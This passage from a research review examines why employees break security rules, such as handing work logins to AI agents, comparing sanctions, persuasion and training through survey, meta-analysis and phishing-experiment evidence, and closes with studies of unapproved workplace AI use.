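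The result for response cost is surprising, because cost is the sales manager's main problem. Lowry and colleagues also found no effect of cost "as currently measured", but they found that the rewards of the risky act strongly reduced protection motivation. In her case, the cost and the reward are the same three hours, which the agent saves her if she hands over her login and which she loses if she does the records herself. A survey could count those hours as either, so the finding on rewards is a good reason to take cost seriously. However, that finding may rest on few studies. Haag and colleagues reviewed 67 papers published from 2005 to 2017, and fewer than one in ten measured either kind of reward the theory describes, inner rewards such as pleasure and outside ones such as approval.

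An experiment on password sharing found a clear link between cost and employees' intention to follow the rules. Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev (2025), in *The Role of Employees' Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance*, asked 437 full-time employees in the United States to imagine working for a cloud company with a security certificate. Some read that breaking the certificate's rules was likely to cause a serious breach, others that it was unlikely to do much harm. A similar pair of texts described the danger of losing customers. Everyone then read a version of Siponen and Vance's scenario about sharing a password with a co-worker and said whether they would follow the rules.

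The strongest influence on people's intention to follow the rules was how burdensome they found them, with a standardised coefficient of −0.320. Fear came next at 0.269. Believing that the safe act works, or that one can do it, had no significant effect, contrary to both meta-analyses. This may be because keeping a password to yourself is easy and nearly everyone was already confident, averaging 5.9 out of 7, so confidence varied too little to explain differences in intention.

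The texts about breaches changed what people believed much more than what they intended. Employees who read the two alarming texts rated the security threat at 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.79 among those who read the two reassuring ones. But the perceived threat had no significant direct effect on intention. It worked only by increasing fear, with a coefficient of 0.145, and fear then increased intention. Multiplying the two gives

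0.145 × 0.269 = 0.039

A large rise in perceived threat (one standard deviation) goes with a rise of only about 0.04 standard deviations in the intention to follow the rules.

The coefficient for cost is less certain than this comparison suggests. Danylak and colleagues assigned the threats at random, but they measured cost rather than assigning it, and they did so after people had stated their intentions. Someone who had just said they would share the password might have described the rules as a burden to justify it.

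### Doubts about the surveys

Haag and colleagues found that 76% of the 67 papers relied on a survey at a single point in time, and only 3% used field experiments. Like the deterrence surveys, these single surveys can't show what caused what. In five of the papers, people who felt more vulnerable were less motivated to protect themselves. This contradicts the theory, unless the more motivated people felt safer because they had already taken precautions.

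Denial has received even less study. Only a handful of the papers looked at how people manage their fear instead of the threat, and none did so in a workplace. So we don't know how often a frightening email from an employer leads staff to ignore the problem.

Security messages may also not frighten people. Haag and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which the messages did not cause fear. They also object that some questionnaires measure "fear" with statements such as "My computer might become unusable due to malware", which a calm person could agree with. Lowry and colleagues later concluded that fear mattered more than the threat itself. If the studies they combined used similar questions, part of that effect may come from a sense of vulnerability or ordinary worry.

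Another criticism is that employees get no feedback when their precautions work. A smoker who quits may soon notice that she is less short of breath, but an employee who protects her login can't see the thefts she prevents, and may not notice a successful one either. Haag and colleagues therefore recommend tools and training that show people what their precautions achieve. For example, after the sales manager connects an agent through the approved button, the CRM could notify her when it blocks the agent from opening a file outside her contact notes.

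### A danger that falls on the employer

Health warnings usually describe harm to the reader, but if an attacker uses the sales manager's login to steal the customer list, most of the loss falls on her employer and its customers.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that letting the agent use her login on a given Friday leads to a theft, which would cost the company $500,000. The company's expected loss is $500, so it would rather she spent three hours doing the data entry herself, unless her time is worth more than about $167 an hour. For her, a theft might mean 20 unpleasant hours of meetings and apologies, so her expected loss is 0.02 hours, or just over a minute. A warning that tripled her estimate of the danger would add less than three minutes to that loss, while the agent saves her three hours. These numbers are invented, but the gap is so wide that different ones would rarely reverse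 the result.

This may help explain why Mou and colleagues found that the relationships in the theory were generally weaker at work than in private life. Danylak and colleagues also asked people to explain how afraid they would be if they broke the rules. Only a fifth of the 353 usable answers gave harm to the company as a direct reason. People often mentioned losing their job or a general dislike of breaking rules.

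An employer could make the danger personal by adding a penalty to the warning, as Johnston and colleagues did in 2015, but the warning would then rely partly on deterrence. Haag and colleagues suggest appealing to empathy instead. Psychologists have found that such appeals make a warning more effective when the threat also affects other people, and that people are less inclined to deny a threat when it is to others. None of the security papers Haag and colleagues reviewed had tested this.

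Such an appeal might work better if it were about customers rather than the company. The sales manager knows some customers by name and could picture one of them getting a call from a fraudster who has read her notes. Danylak and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle whether this would work. Employees who saw a greater danger of losing customers were slightly less willing to follow the rules (a coefficient of −0.135), but the experiment's text was about the company losing business, not harm to customers. Danylak and colleagues also caution against relying much on this result until someone repeats it.

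### Does training change behaviour?

The largest field trials of security training have dealt with phishing, because an employer can send fake phishing emails and count who clicks. Employees who click usually see a web page that explains their mistake. This method is called embedded training, and security companies sell it widely.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. They randomly chose half of the employees to see a training page if they fell for an email, for instance by entering a password or enabling a harmful attachment. They also randomly varied whether the emails carried a warning. Because the groups were almost equal in size, the table divides the 117,864 emails evenly between them.

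| What employees saw | Times they fell for an email | Approximate share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| No training page | 2,155 | 3.7% |
| Training page after falling for one | 2,730 | 4.6% |
| No warning on the email | 2,994 | 7.6% |
| Short warning on the email | 998 | 2.5% |
| Detailed warning on the email | 893 | 2.3% |

The training page made things worse. Employees in that group fell for about a quarter more emails than the others. Lain and colleagues suspect that the page created a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative. Reading the page was also voluntary.

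Warnings on the emails cut the number of successful attacks by about two thirds. Warnings that listed the reasons for suspicion did not help significantly more than warnings with one general sentence. The real benefit may be smaller, because the company put these warnings only on the fake emails, not on genuine messages that looked suspicious. Employees could have learned that a warning meant a test.

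*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found a small benefit from training. The study covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider, who received one fake email a month for eight months. A control group saw only an error page after clicking. The other four groups saw training pages that were plain or interactive, and general or specific to the email.

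On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more, since 1.8% of recipients clicked on one about an Outlook password and 30.8% on one about holiday policy. The average also includes people in the trained groups who had never seen a training page because they had not yet clicked on anything. If a third of the people in the trained groups had seen one by the time a typical email arrived, the benefit for that third would be about five points, which is more useful but still too little to protect anyone from a convincing email.

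Few people paid attention to the training. Over half of the visits lasted less than 10 seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of them. By contrast, volunteers in one earlier laboratory study spent 15 minutes on training, which may help explain why laboratory results look better.

Making people read more may not stop them from clicking. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received the lesson but didn't finish it. But each additional plain page that people completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. People chose whether to finish, and only those who kept clicking could complete several pages, so both results may partly reflect differences between the people rather than the effect of the training.

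*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing exercises involving 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020, to try to separate people's lasting habits from the effect of their last mistake. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. Clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of clicking next time by somewhere between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Because everyone who clicked also saw a page, the effects of the click and the page can't be separated.

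The added risk largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails, but it rose slightly when the page marked up the clues in the email. This fits protection motivation theory, since reporting is a simple action people can take. It is not strong evidence, because each exercise used a different email and page, so the pages that seemed to work may have come with emails that taught people more.

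### How long training lasts

UC San Diego Health also requires all staff to take a security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken it and how often they clicked. Those who had finished it in the past month did about as well as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

The yearly course more likely had little effect on employees' behaviour than a permanent one, though either would produce the same result. In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues describe, scores on security quizzes fell back to their original level within four or five months, and in one case within a month.

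Occasional short reminder emails may work as well as training, and they are much cheaper for employers. In a later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and colleagues found a small benefit from training. But according to Ho and colleagues, trained employees did no better than those who received only emails warning of consequences if they failed again.

More demanding training may work better. Puhakainen and Siponen (2010), in *Improving Employees' Compliance Through Information Systems Security Training*, studied training meant to make employees think an argument through rather than just hear it. They used action research, in which researchers help an organisation change something and study the results as they go. To help plan the training, they gave employees a questionnaire that asked, for example, where to find the company's security instructions. They report that the training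 improved compliance with the company's policy, but that continuing communication was also necessary. Action research usually has no control group, so the attention from researchers and managers might have helped as much as the lessons.

### Errors and choices

These trials, like the phishing experiment on punishment, are a limited guide to how employees will use agents, because giving an agent a login is a deliberate choice. Once people recognise a phishing email, they have no reason to click on it, so knowledge should be enough to protect them. The sales manager may know exactly what her login gives access to and still want her three hours back. If a lesson barely changes behaviour when the safe choice takes no extra effort, it will probably do even less when the safe choice takes her most of an afternoon.

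On the other hand, recognizing phishing is harder to teach than a rule about agents. Criminals keep inventing new disguises, and employees have to spot each one in the middle of other work. A rule about agents can be a single sentence that applies the same way every time, so training might work well for people who have never heard the rule. But Okta's survey suggests that this group is small.

The finding about attention probably applies to AI agents too, since people who close a page about phishing within 10 seconds are unlikely to study one about agents. The two-thirds drop from warnings on emails is less likely to carry over in full. People learned from those warnings that a message looked suspicious, but the sales manager already knows that she is connecting an agent. A notice on the page where she clicks "allow" could still help if it included something she didn't know, such as that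 the agent will be able to delete every customer record she can see. It could also link to an approved connection, so that she has a safe alternative.

An employer can test its own training by giving it to some randomly chosen teams first, then using the log to compare their unapproved OAuth grants with those of the other teams. It should also check that staff haven't just switched to giving agents their passwords or access to logged-in sessions.

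The test would also need enough people. Suppose 16% of untrained workers would make an unapproved grant during the test. If training reduced that by a tenth, about the size of the improvement in odds at UC San Diego Health, the company would need roughly 7,900 workers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a notice on the "allow" page reduced it by two thirds, as the warnings did for phishing, about 130 in each group would be enough. These are minimum figures because people in the same team tend to copy each other. Most companies are too small to detect a benefit as small as the one Ho and colleagues found, so they can't conclude that training had no effect just because it appears to make no difference.

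## Which matters more when sanctions and persuasion are measured together?

Researchers who study sanctions, excuses and warnings have mostly asked different people about different rules, so an employer can't rank the three approaches by comparing their published results. Suppose fear of dismissal has a correlation of 0.3 with compliance among bank clerks asked about stealing data, while belief in a warning has a correlation of 0.4 among students asked about antivirus software. The gap could come from the people, the act or the wording of the questions. Moody, Siponen and Pahnila (2018), in *Toward a Unified Model of Information Security Policy Compliance*, make this complaint about their own field. They cite the philosopher Larry Laudan, who argued that scientists judge a theory against its rivals and not in "a competitive vacuum".

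A fair comparison has to measure or vary both influences among the same people and for the same violation. It should also measure both equally well. If a questionnaire has six careful questions about excuses and one vague question about punishment, excuses will probably predict behaviour better even if both matter equally, because random error weakens a correlation. Both influences also have to differ between people. If everyone in the sales manager's company expects the same written warning, the warning can't explain why some give agents their logins and others don't, even if it restrains them all.

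### What the pooled studies show

*Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) combines 25 studies of compliance with security policy and sorts 105 of the influences in them into 17 categories. Its effect sizes can be read roughly as correlations. Where there was enough data, it also separates studies of security policy in general from studies of specific rules, such as those on internet use or backups.

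| What employees believe | All studies | General policy | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying is a good thing (attitude) | 0.571 | – | – |
| Breaking the rule is wrong (personal norms) | 0.543 | – | – |
| People who matter to me expect me to comply | 0.536 | 0.631 | 0.198 |
| The employer would detect a violation | 0.411 | 0.452 | 0.259 |
| The safe act works | 0.398 | 0.322 | 0.463 |
| I can do the safe act | 0.384 | 0.435 | 0.340 |
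| An attack would be serious | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.311 |
| Complying is costly | −0.331 | −0.317 | −0.371 |
| Punishment is likely | 0.325 | – | – |
| An attack is likely | 0.178 | 0.279 | 0.062 |
| Punishment would be severe | 0.111 | 0.286 | 0.044 |
| Complying brings a reward | 0.048 | 0.084 | −0.148 |

The other five categories, which include the commitment of top managers and the usefulness of the system, fall between 0.33 and 0.47.

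In Cram and colleagues' figures, rewards and the severity of punishment have only a weak link with compliance, but the chance of detection has a larger effect size than either of the beliefs about the safe act. Their conclusion says only that rewards and punishment are weakly linked with compliance, so a company that read nothing else might give up monitoring as well as harsh penalties. The figures support giving up only the harsh penalties.

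The last column is the most relevant to AI agents, because a ban on giving them logins is a specific rule. In that column, other people's expectations have less influence than the chance of detection, and the strongest influences are whether the safe act works and how much trouble it is. One possible reason is that people answer general questions by describing what kind of employee they are. Someone who says "I comply with my employer's policy" and "my boss expects me to comply" may be calling herself a good employee both times, while a question about backups makes her think about backups. But the column rests on few studies, and for the two strongest influences the differences between general and specific rules were too small to be reliable. Cram and colleagues also had too little data to make this comparison for attitude and personal norms.

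The average effect size for rewards is nearly zero because it combines studies with opposite results. The effect size was 0.193 in three studies of whether employees said they already complied, and −0.274 in three studies of whether they intended to.

A larger analysis by Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot (2019), also called *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, covered 95 papers and 401 variables, again in 17 categories. According to *A summary of prior studies*, the effect sizes for severity of punishment and for detection were both between 0.30 and 0.50. In the smaller analysis, severity ranked near the bottom, at 0.111.

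The choice of studies probably explains part of the change. The 2017 analysis left out research on computer abuse and other misuse, while the 2019 one covered violations as well as compliance. Trang and Brendel found that severity mattered more for malicious acts, so including studies of abuse should raise the average effect of severity. The sales manager isn't abusing anything, so the lower figure may be the better guide for her.

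The 2019 paper also includes a relative weight analysis, which divides the explained differences in compliance among overlapping influences. This avoids the advantage that sanctions gained from being entered earlier in Vance and colleagues' staged model. But the paper is a meta-analysis, so its correlations come from different sets of studies, few of which measured everything in the same people. They can show which beliefs tend to go with compliance, but comparing sanctions and persuasion directly as remedies requires testing both in one study.

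### Eleven theories in one questionnaire

Moody and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They sent a paper questionnaire to Finnish graduates with work experience, and 274 replied. Each read one scenario from Siponen and Vance's survey, such as a manager sharing his password with a co-worker, and answered questions drawn from 11 theories. Deterrence theory explained 38% of the differences in people's intention to break the rule, and neutralization theory explained 35%. Protection motivation theory explained 53%, or 60% in the version that includes costs and rewards.

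On these figures, deterrence and excuses explain about the same share of the differences in intention, and protection motivation explains more than either. But a theory with more factors nearly always explains more, and the percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's own table of correlations. In that table, none of the six excuses has a correlation above 0.12 with intention, and no measure of sanctions reaches 0.06. Together, six excuses with such weak correlations would explain about 3% of the differences. Measurement error can't account for the gap between that and the reported 35%, so the ranking deserves little weight.

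Moody and colleagues then merged the theories into a single model and tested it on 393 other graduates. Punishment had no significant effect on intention. The strongest influence was "role values", the extent to which a person thinks the act suits the job and is acceptable in it.

This looks like a clear defeat for punishment until we look at what beat it. To measure role values, Moody and colleagues asked whether the character's behaviour was smart, acceptable and justified by the nature of the work. Someone who has just agreed with all that will find it hard to say they would act differently, and the correlation between role values and intention was 0.833. Punishment had a correlation of −0.235 with intention and −0.218 with role values. With only these two predictors, the standardised coefficient for punishment is

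(−0.235 − 0.833 × (−0.218)) / (1 − 0.218²) = −0.056

A model that includes a near-copy of the outcome leaves almost nothing for other influences to explain. The burden of complying and the rewards of breaking the rule, both measured mostly by questions about time, also had no significant effect in the model. If the result proved that punishment doesn't matter, it would also prove that the sales manager doesn't care about her three hours.

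Moody and colleagues used excuses to predict whether people denied the security problem and punishment to predict what people intended to do, so their model didn't compare the two directly. In most of their punishment questions, they also either assumed that management already knew of the violation or left out the chance of discovery. Siponen and Vance's survey has the same weakness.

Another possible explanation, from Moody and colleagues, is that employers seldom punish people for sharing passwords or leaving computers unlocked. They argue that more monitoring would achieve little unless staff saw examples of people getting caught. This agrees with Hensel and Kacprzak's analysis of company records, which found that a reminder had no effect but real punishment worked.

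Later tests of the model don't settle the question. Masuch, Hengstler and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Research of Moody, Siponen, and Pahnila's Unified Model*, found support in Germany for seven of its eight relationships. But they tested the refined version, from which Moody and colleagues had already removed punishment. Gerdin (2025), in *Validating and extending the unified model of information security policy compliance*, suggests that some influences in the model may work through others. If punishment works this way, for example by changing what staff regard as acceptable in their job, a test of its direct effect would miss this indirect one.

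The finding on role values is still useful. A sales manager who thinks using an agent is a sensible way to do her job is unlikely to feel a ban applies to people like her. Moody and colleagues advise employers to write rules that fit the work and to explain why the work requires each one.

### Punishment against fairness, colleagues and rewards

In *Exploring the effects of organizational justice, personal ethics and sanction*, Li, Sarathy and colleagues (2014) compared two reasons staff follow rules on internet use. Under command and control, they obey because of sanctions. Under self-regulation, they obey because they think the rule is right and the employer fair. The study found self-regulation more effective, though formal sanctions also had an effect, mainly through their certainty. *Understanding Compliance with Internet Use Policy* (Li, Sarathy and Zhang, 2010), an earlier conference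 paper on the same contrast, reported that fair treatment directly increased employees' intention to comply and also strengthened their belief that internet abuse was wrong.

Son (2011) asked 602 employees in the United States whether they regarded the security policy as legitimate and whether their values matched the organisation's. When the model included these two beliefs, neither the certainty nor the severity of punishment significantly predicted compliance. This result may not generalise. Yazdanmehr, Wang and Yang (2020) note in *Peers matter* that Alzahrani and colleagues (2018) found no significant link between the same two beliefs and compliance.

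If legitimacy matters, the way an employer introduces a rule affects how well it works. The sales manager might accept a ban if the IT department has first watched her update records and explained what an agent could do with her login, but the same ban may seem arbitrary if it arrives in a mass email.

The comparison between the employer's penalties and colleagues' disapproval is harder to interpret. Guo and Yuan's *The effects of multilevel sanctions on information security violations* (2012) found that penalties had less effect than colleagues' disapproval and the employee's own guilt, but it used a mediating model, in which one influence can act through another. Suppose the company gives a salesman a written warning for sharing his login, and his team starts to treat the habit as stupid. A colleague who then stops sharing may be responding to the team, but the team would not have changed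 its mind without the warning. The penalty could appear to have no effect in the final step of such a model, even though it started the process.

*Organizations' Information Security Policy Compliance* (Chen, Ramamurthy and Wen, 2012) compares punishment with rewards in an online experiment with employees. Intention to comply was stronger when either was higher, and the effect of each depended on the level of the other. Chen and colleagues suggest rewards as an alternative for organisations where sanctions have failed.

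This is more favourable to rewards than the pooled studies. Yazdanmehr and colleagues point out that most organisations rely on sanctions and rarely reward compliance, so many people who answer survey questions about rewards have never been offered one. Experiments are better suited to judging new remedies because researchers can describe a reward that employees don't already have, although people may respond differently to a real bonus than to one in a scenario. It would also be hard in practice to reward the sales manager for keeping her login to herself, since the company can't easily tell whether she has.

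Sanctions and persuasion can also work in the same message. Johnston, Warkentin and Siponen (2015), in *An Enhanced Fear Appeal Rhetorical Framework*, added threats of sanctions to security warnings and tested them on Finnish city government employees using hypothetical scenarios. Threats of informal sanctions made the warnings more persuasive, but threats of formal ones did not. An employer could therefore add a line to its warning about how account managers would feel if a colleague's agent leaked their customer contacts, while a line about disciplinary action might add little.

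These comparisons suggest that personal beliefs and colleagues' opinions matter more than the employer's penalties. But formal sanctions had some effect in Li and colleagues' study and a clear effect in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Their effect tends to disappear when a statistical model also includes guilt, values or the team's attitudes, all of which an employer's penalties might influence.

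### Different workers, different remedies

An average can also hide people who respond in opposite ways. In the survey by Jaeger, Eckhardt and Kroenung (2021), the severity of punishment mattered more than its certainty to employees who followed the policy despite disliking it, while those who liked the policy followed their own norms. Severity was the weakest part of deterrence in the 2017 analysis.

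By definition, everyone in the group that responded to sanctions complies with the rules. Employers most want to influence the employees who dislike the rules and break them, and the same threat may have already failed to deter those employees. A harsher or more likely penalty might still deter some of them, but this comparison can't show how many.

Other surveys also find that the effect of sanctions depends on the employee. Liu and colleagues (2022), listed in *A summary of prior studies*, found that expecting punishment had more influence on staff with little commitment to their organisation. *Should I really do that?* reports a quantile regression on American data, which estimates effects separately for people who are less and more inclined to comply. The effects of the certainty and severity of punishment both differed significantly between them.

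An invented example shows how much the mix of workers can matter. Suppose that, at companies with 1,000 workers each, 10% of those who accept the ban on giving agents their logins break it anyway, compared with 50% of those who think it is red tape. A threat halves the rate only among workers who think the ban is red tape, while persuasion halves it only among those who accept the ban.

| Handovers with | 800 accept the rule, 200 don't | 900 accept the rule, 100 don't |
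|---|---|---|
| No action | 180 | 140 |
| Threat | 130 | 115 |
| Persuasion | 140 | 95 |
| Both | 90 | 70 |

The threat of sanctions works slightly better in one company and persuasion works clearly better in the other, even though the same kinds of people respond in the same ways in both. Researchers who surveyed only one company could therefore honestly report the opposite of what researchers at the other would find.

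The table assumes that the threat does no harm. If it annoyed the willing staff enough to raise their handover rate from 10% to 12%, the second company would have 133 handovers, only seven fewer than it started with. This risk is real, since Li and colleagues' 2010 survey of 246 people linked harsh sanctions to weaker intentions to comply among those with stronger norms.

The sales manager may not always belong to the same group. She can accept the rule against telling colleagues her password and still think it absurd to apply that rule to software that only edits contact notes. An employer would therefore learn more by asking staff what they think of this particular rule than by classifying them as loyal or disloyal.

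The sales manager's coworkers also influence her behavior. Yazdanmehr and colleagues found that sanctions and self-regulation both had weaker effects on employees who were easily influenced by others, and in workplaces where following the rules was the norm. If she looks to her team for guidance and the whole team gives agents their work logins, threats and her own conscience may both have little effect.

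### From a correlation to a remedy

Even a perfect ranking of beliefs wouldn't tell an employer which remedy to buy. It can't give staff a better attitude in the way it can send an email or review a list of OAuth grants. The effect of a remedy depends on how far it shifts a belief and on how much that shift then changes behaviour:

effect of the remedy = change in the belief × effect of the belief on behaviour

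If we generously assume that the correlations in the 2017 analysis are entirely causal, a training course that improves attitudes by 0.1 standard deviations would raise compliance by 0.1 × 0.571, or about 0.06 standard deviations. A notice that the company checks OAuth grants every week might raise workers' expected chance of detection by 0.5 standard deviations, which would raise compliance by 0.5 × 0.411, or about 0.21. The notice would raise compliance more than three times as much as the course, although detection has the smaller correlation with compliance. The assumed changes in attitudes and expected detection are invented, but Cram and colleagues remark that the beliefs at the top of their 2017 ranking are arguably the hardest for managers to change.

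The correlations are probably not entirely causal. In most of these surveys, people reported their beliefs and intentions in the same questionnaire, so a wish to appear consistent or responsible could affect both. This probably makes persuasion look stronger relative to sanctions, because attitude and personal norms are close in meaning to intention, while the chance of detection is a belief about the employer. The order of the categories may partly reflect how closely each question resembles the outcome.

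Habits can also shape opinions, in which case changing the sales manager's opinion wouldn't necessarily change what she does.

The surveys also don't measure what people do. Only five of the 25 studies in the 2017 analysis asked about present compliance, and even those relied on statements such as "I comply with the policy". Answers to such general questions can be unreliable. In a comparison that Moody and colleagues repeat, most people would say no if asked whether they break the law, but might answer differently if asked whether they ever drive over the speed limit. Scenarios are more specific, but people responding to them are still guessing what they would do, without a real deadline to meet.

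To compare the two remedies properly, a company could extend the random test of training to four groups of teams. One would receive a notice about monitoring and penalties, another an explanation of the risks with answers to common excuses, a third both and a fourth neither. Comparing the groups would show how well each remedy works and whether the threat of penalties makes the persuasion less effective.

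Counting only OAuth grants could make the threat of punishment look more effective than it is, because a threat gives staff more reason than an explanation does to switch to giving agents their passwords, which the count would miss. Asking staff anonymously about passwords and open sessions would help to reveal this switch.

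## What do studies of unapproved AI use at work show?

Nobody appears to have run such a comparison on AI agents, and no published study of deterrence, neutralization or protection motivation seems to measure handovers. The closest evidence is about workers who use software, and more recently chatbots, that their employer hasn't approved. Like the sales manager, they usually break the rule to get their work done, but most don't give the software a login.

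### Unapproved software

Silic, Barlow and Back (2017), in *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence*, surveyed employees of four organisations about shadow IT. Their study covers actual use as well as intentions, which is rare in this field. Neither sanctions nor shame reduced employees' intention to use shadow IT. But employees who felt that their good work had earned them an exception, an excuse known as the metaphor of the ledger, were more likely both to intend to use it and to do so.

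The ledger excuse comes most easily to good employees, which is awkward for employers. If the sales manager has followed every other rule for six years, she can use that record to excuse breaking this one, and praising her for it might strengthen the excuse. The field experiment on passwords didn't cover this excuse, but a trainer could point out that a thief who gets her login can copy the same customer list however many rules she has followed.

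Silic and colleagues also found that deterrents and excuses both influence shame. A threat may therefore make a worker more ashamed of using an unapproved tool without making her stop, and the shame would give her a reason to hide what she is doing.

*Understanding Shadow IT usage intention* reports a similar result from an online survey that recruited people mainly through LinkedIn. Neither sanctions nor personal norms influenced people's intention to use shadow IT. That intention depended on how much the software would help them at work, how easy it was to use and what the people around them thought of it.

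The result for personal norms is as discouraging for persuasion as the other result is for punishment. It also conflicts with the pooled studies of security policy, where personal norms were among the strongest influences. Perhaps people who would feel guilty about leaking a customer list don't feel guilty about installing an unapproved app. If so, an employer has to convince them that installing the app is wrong before it can appeal to their conscience.

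### Studies of generative AI

The most direct test of deterrence and neutralization on generative AI, *Examining business students' intentions to misuse ChatGPT*, surveyed 413 business students in India who had already used ChatGPT for their assignments. Students who accepted excuses for misusing ChatGPT were more inclined to misuse it, and this held for every excuse in the study. Students were less inclined to misuse it if they expected severe formal sanctions, felt sure they would be ashamed or thought it was wrong.

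Sanctions mattered for the students, although they didn't in either survey of shadow IT. One likely reason is that students know cheating is an offence that universities punish. They also cheat for their own benefit, so they can't easily claim to be doing it for the university. Cheating is closer to the malicious acts for which Trang and Brendel found that the severity of punishment mattered more. The sales manager is probably more like the shadow IT users than the students.

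*Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage* (Huang, 2026) describes a planned experiment that has no results yet. Huang treats shadow AI as a kind of rule-breaking that people commit for their employer's benefit, and asks how they justify it when they are short of resources. The experiment will vary the type of task and how strongly people identify with the organisation. Huang expects people to feel both proud and guilty. If they do, a message that only tries to increase the guilt would not reduce the pride, and the most loyal staff may be the hardest to persuade.

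Other researchers have looked at causes beyond the three theories. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage*, surveyed 340 full-time employees. Employees whose company's AI was inadequate were more frustrated with it but less afraid of falling behind in adopting AI, and the two feelings affected unapproved use differently. Frank et al. (2025), in *Far Enough to Share*, ask whether people give AI tools sensitive data because the consequences feel remote. Perozzo, Ravarini and colleagues (2025), in the theoretical paper *From Shadows to Syntax*, attribute unapproved AI use to strain in the organisation and to users' rationalisations.

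Silic also returned to the subject in a 2025 article with two co-authors, where he calls shadow AI a "sociotechnical governance failure", a phrase that Canale and Soulis quote. That description puts much of the blame on how the organisation runs its technology. None of this work tests protection motivation theory, so there is little basis for saying how well warnings would work on staff who use unapproved AI.

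All of this evidence also concerns AI in general rather than agents. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 32 senior staff at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Staff at 26 of the organisations used unapproved AI, and some interviewees thought 80% or 90% of their colleagues did. But the interviewees described people typing questions into public chatbots and reported no use of agents, though senior staff may not know about every agent.

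The interviews also suggest why threats have little effect. Administrators with high-level access to company systems were using unapproved AI too, and one interviewee had used it to prepare a technical report. An employee who knows this will doubt that anyone will punish her, and she can excuse her own use by telling herself that the people who enforce the rule don't follow it.

### What workers give as their reasons

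Large surveys provide more evidence about motives, although their questions don't follow the theories. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* reports a survey by the security company BlackFog of 2,000 employees at British and American companies with more than 500 staff. Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds* describes a 2025 survey of 5,200 knowledge workers by 1Password, which makes a password manager. Canale and Soulis quote a third survey, a 2025 study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. The table adds one answer from Okta's survey. The samples and questions differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

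| What workers said | Share | Survey | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is acceptable if it means faster work or a met deadline | 60% | BlackFog | A cost-benefit choice, or the defence of necessity |
| The employer will overlook it if the results are good | 21% | BlackFog | A low expected chance of punishment |
| My employer encourages experiments with AI | 73% | 1Password | Grounds for denying responsibility |
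| I have used AI in ways that break my employer's policy | 44% | Melbourne and KPMG | Knowledge of the rule |
| I didn't know I needed approval (users of unapproved tools only) | 6% | Okta | Ignorance of the rule |

The 60% figure seems to support the decision rule, but it also resembles one of Siponen and Vance's statements about excuses, that breaking the policy is all right under a tight deadline. Someone who has weighed the risk could give the same answer as someone who feels guilty about breaking the policy and wants an excuse. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask workers whether they felt guilty, or whether they would stop if their employer checked more often.

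Better detection alone would not deter the 21% who expect no punishment even if the company finds out, because P in the decision rule is close to zero for them. To deter them, the employer would have to act on what it finds.

Ignorance of the rules explains less, because people who say they have broken a policy evidently know that one exists. But many may not understand the danger. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports a poll of 6,500 people by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe, in which 58% of AI users had received no training on AI's security or privacy risks. A warning about those risks could tell these people something new, unlike a reminder of the rule.

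Workers' excuses for using unapproved AI sometimes describe their working conditions accurately. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, an analysis of physicians' written answers, found that they used unapproved AI mainly because they had no approved tools that were accessible and fitted their work. SiliconANGLE's *Shadow AI* (2025) describes Katie Smith, an analyst at a retail chain that blocked all generative AI websites, who used a personal ChatGPT account to help write her work emails. "Retail has never been a technology innovator," she said, which comes close to the type of excuse known as "condemning the condemners". She almost certainly knew the rule, because the sites were blocked. Breaking it doesn't seem to have hurt her career, since she later became a data and AI strategy manager elsewhere.

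### Why workers keep quiet

In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 61% of employees had avoided revealing that they used AI, and 44% admitted breaking a policy. If both figures cover the same employees, at least 17% hid their use without admitting to any breach, and fear of formal sanctions can't easily explain why they hid it.

*Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* (Mizrak, Mert and colleagues, 2026) offers a better explanation of why workers hide their AI use. The researchers surveyed 564 consulting and professional-service employees in Türkiye, all of whom had used generative AI at work, about concealing its help from bosses, colleagues or clients. The factors in their main model explained 39% of the differences in concealment. In a second model, built to predict concealment, anxiety about disclosure accounted for 33% of the factors' total contribution to the predictions, and fear of seeming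 less competent for 24%. Clear policies and adequate official tools were associated with less concealment, but contributed less to the predictions.

IT staff seem to have similar worries. Workers in a report by the software company Ivanti kept quiet about their AI use because they didn't want to look unskilled or replaceable, according to TechRadar's *More than a third of IT workers are using unauthorized AI*.

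Informal sanctions may therefore work against the employer. If the sales manager's colleagues would think less of her for using AI at all, she has a reason to hide even an approved agent, and can avoid their disapproval without changing what she does.

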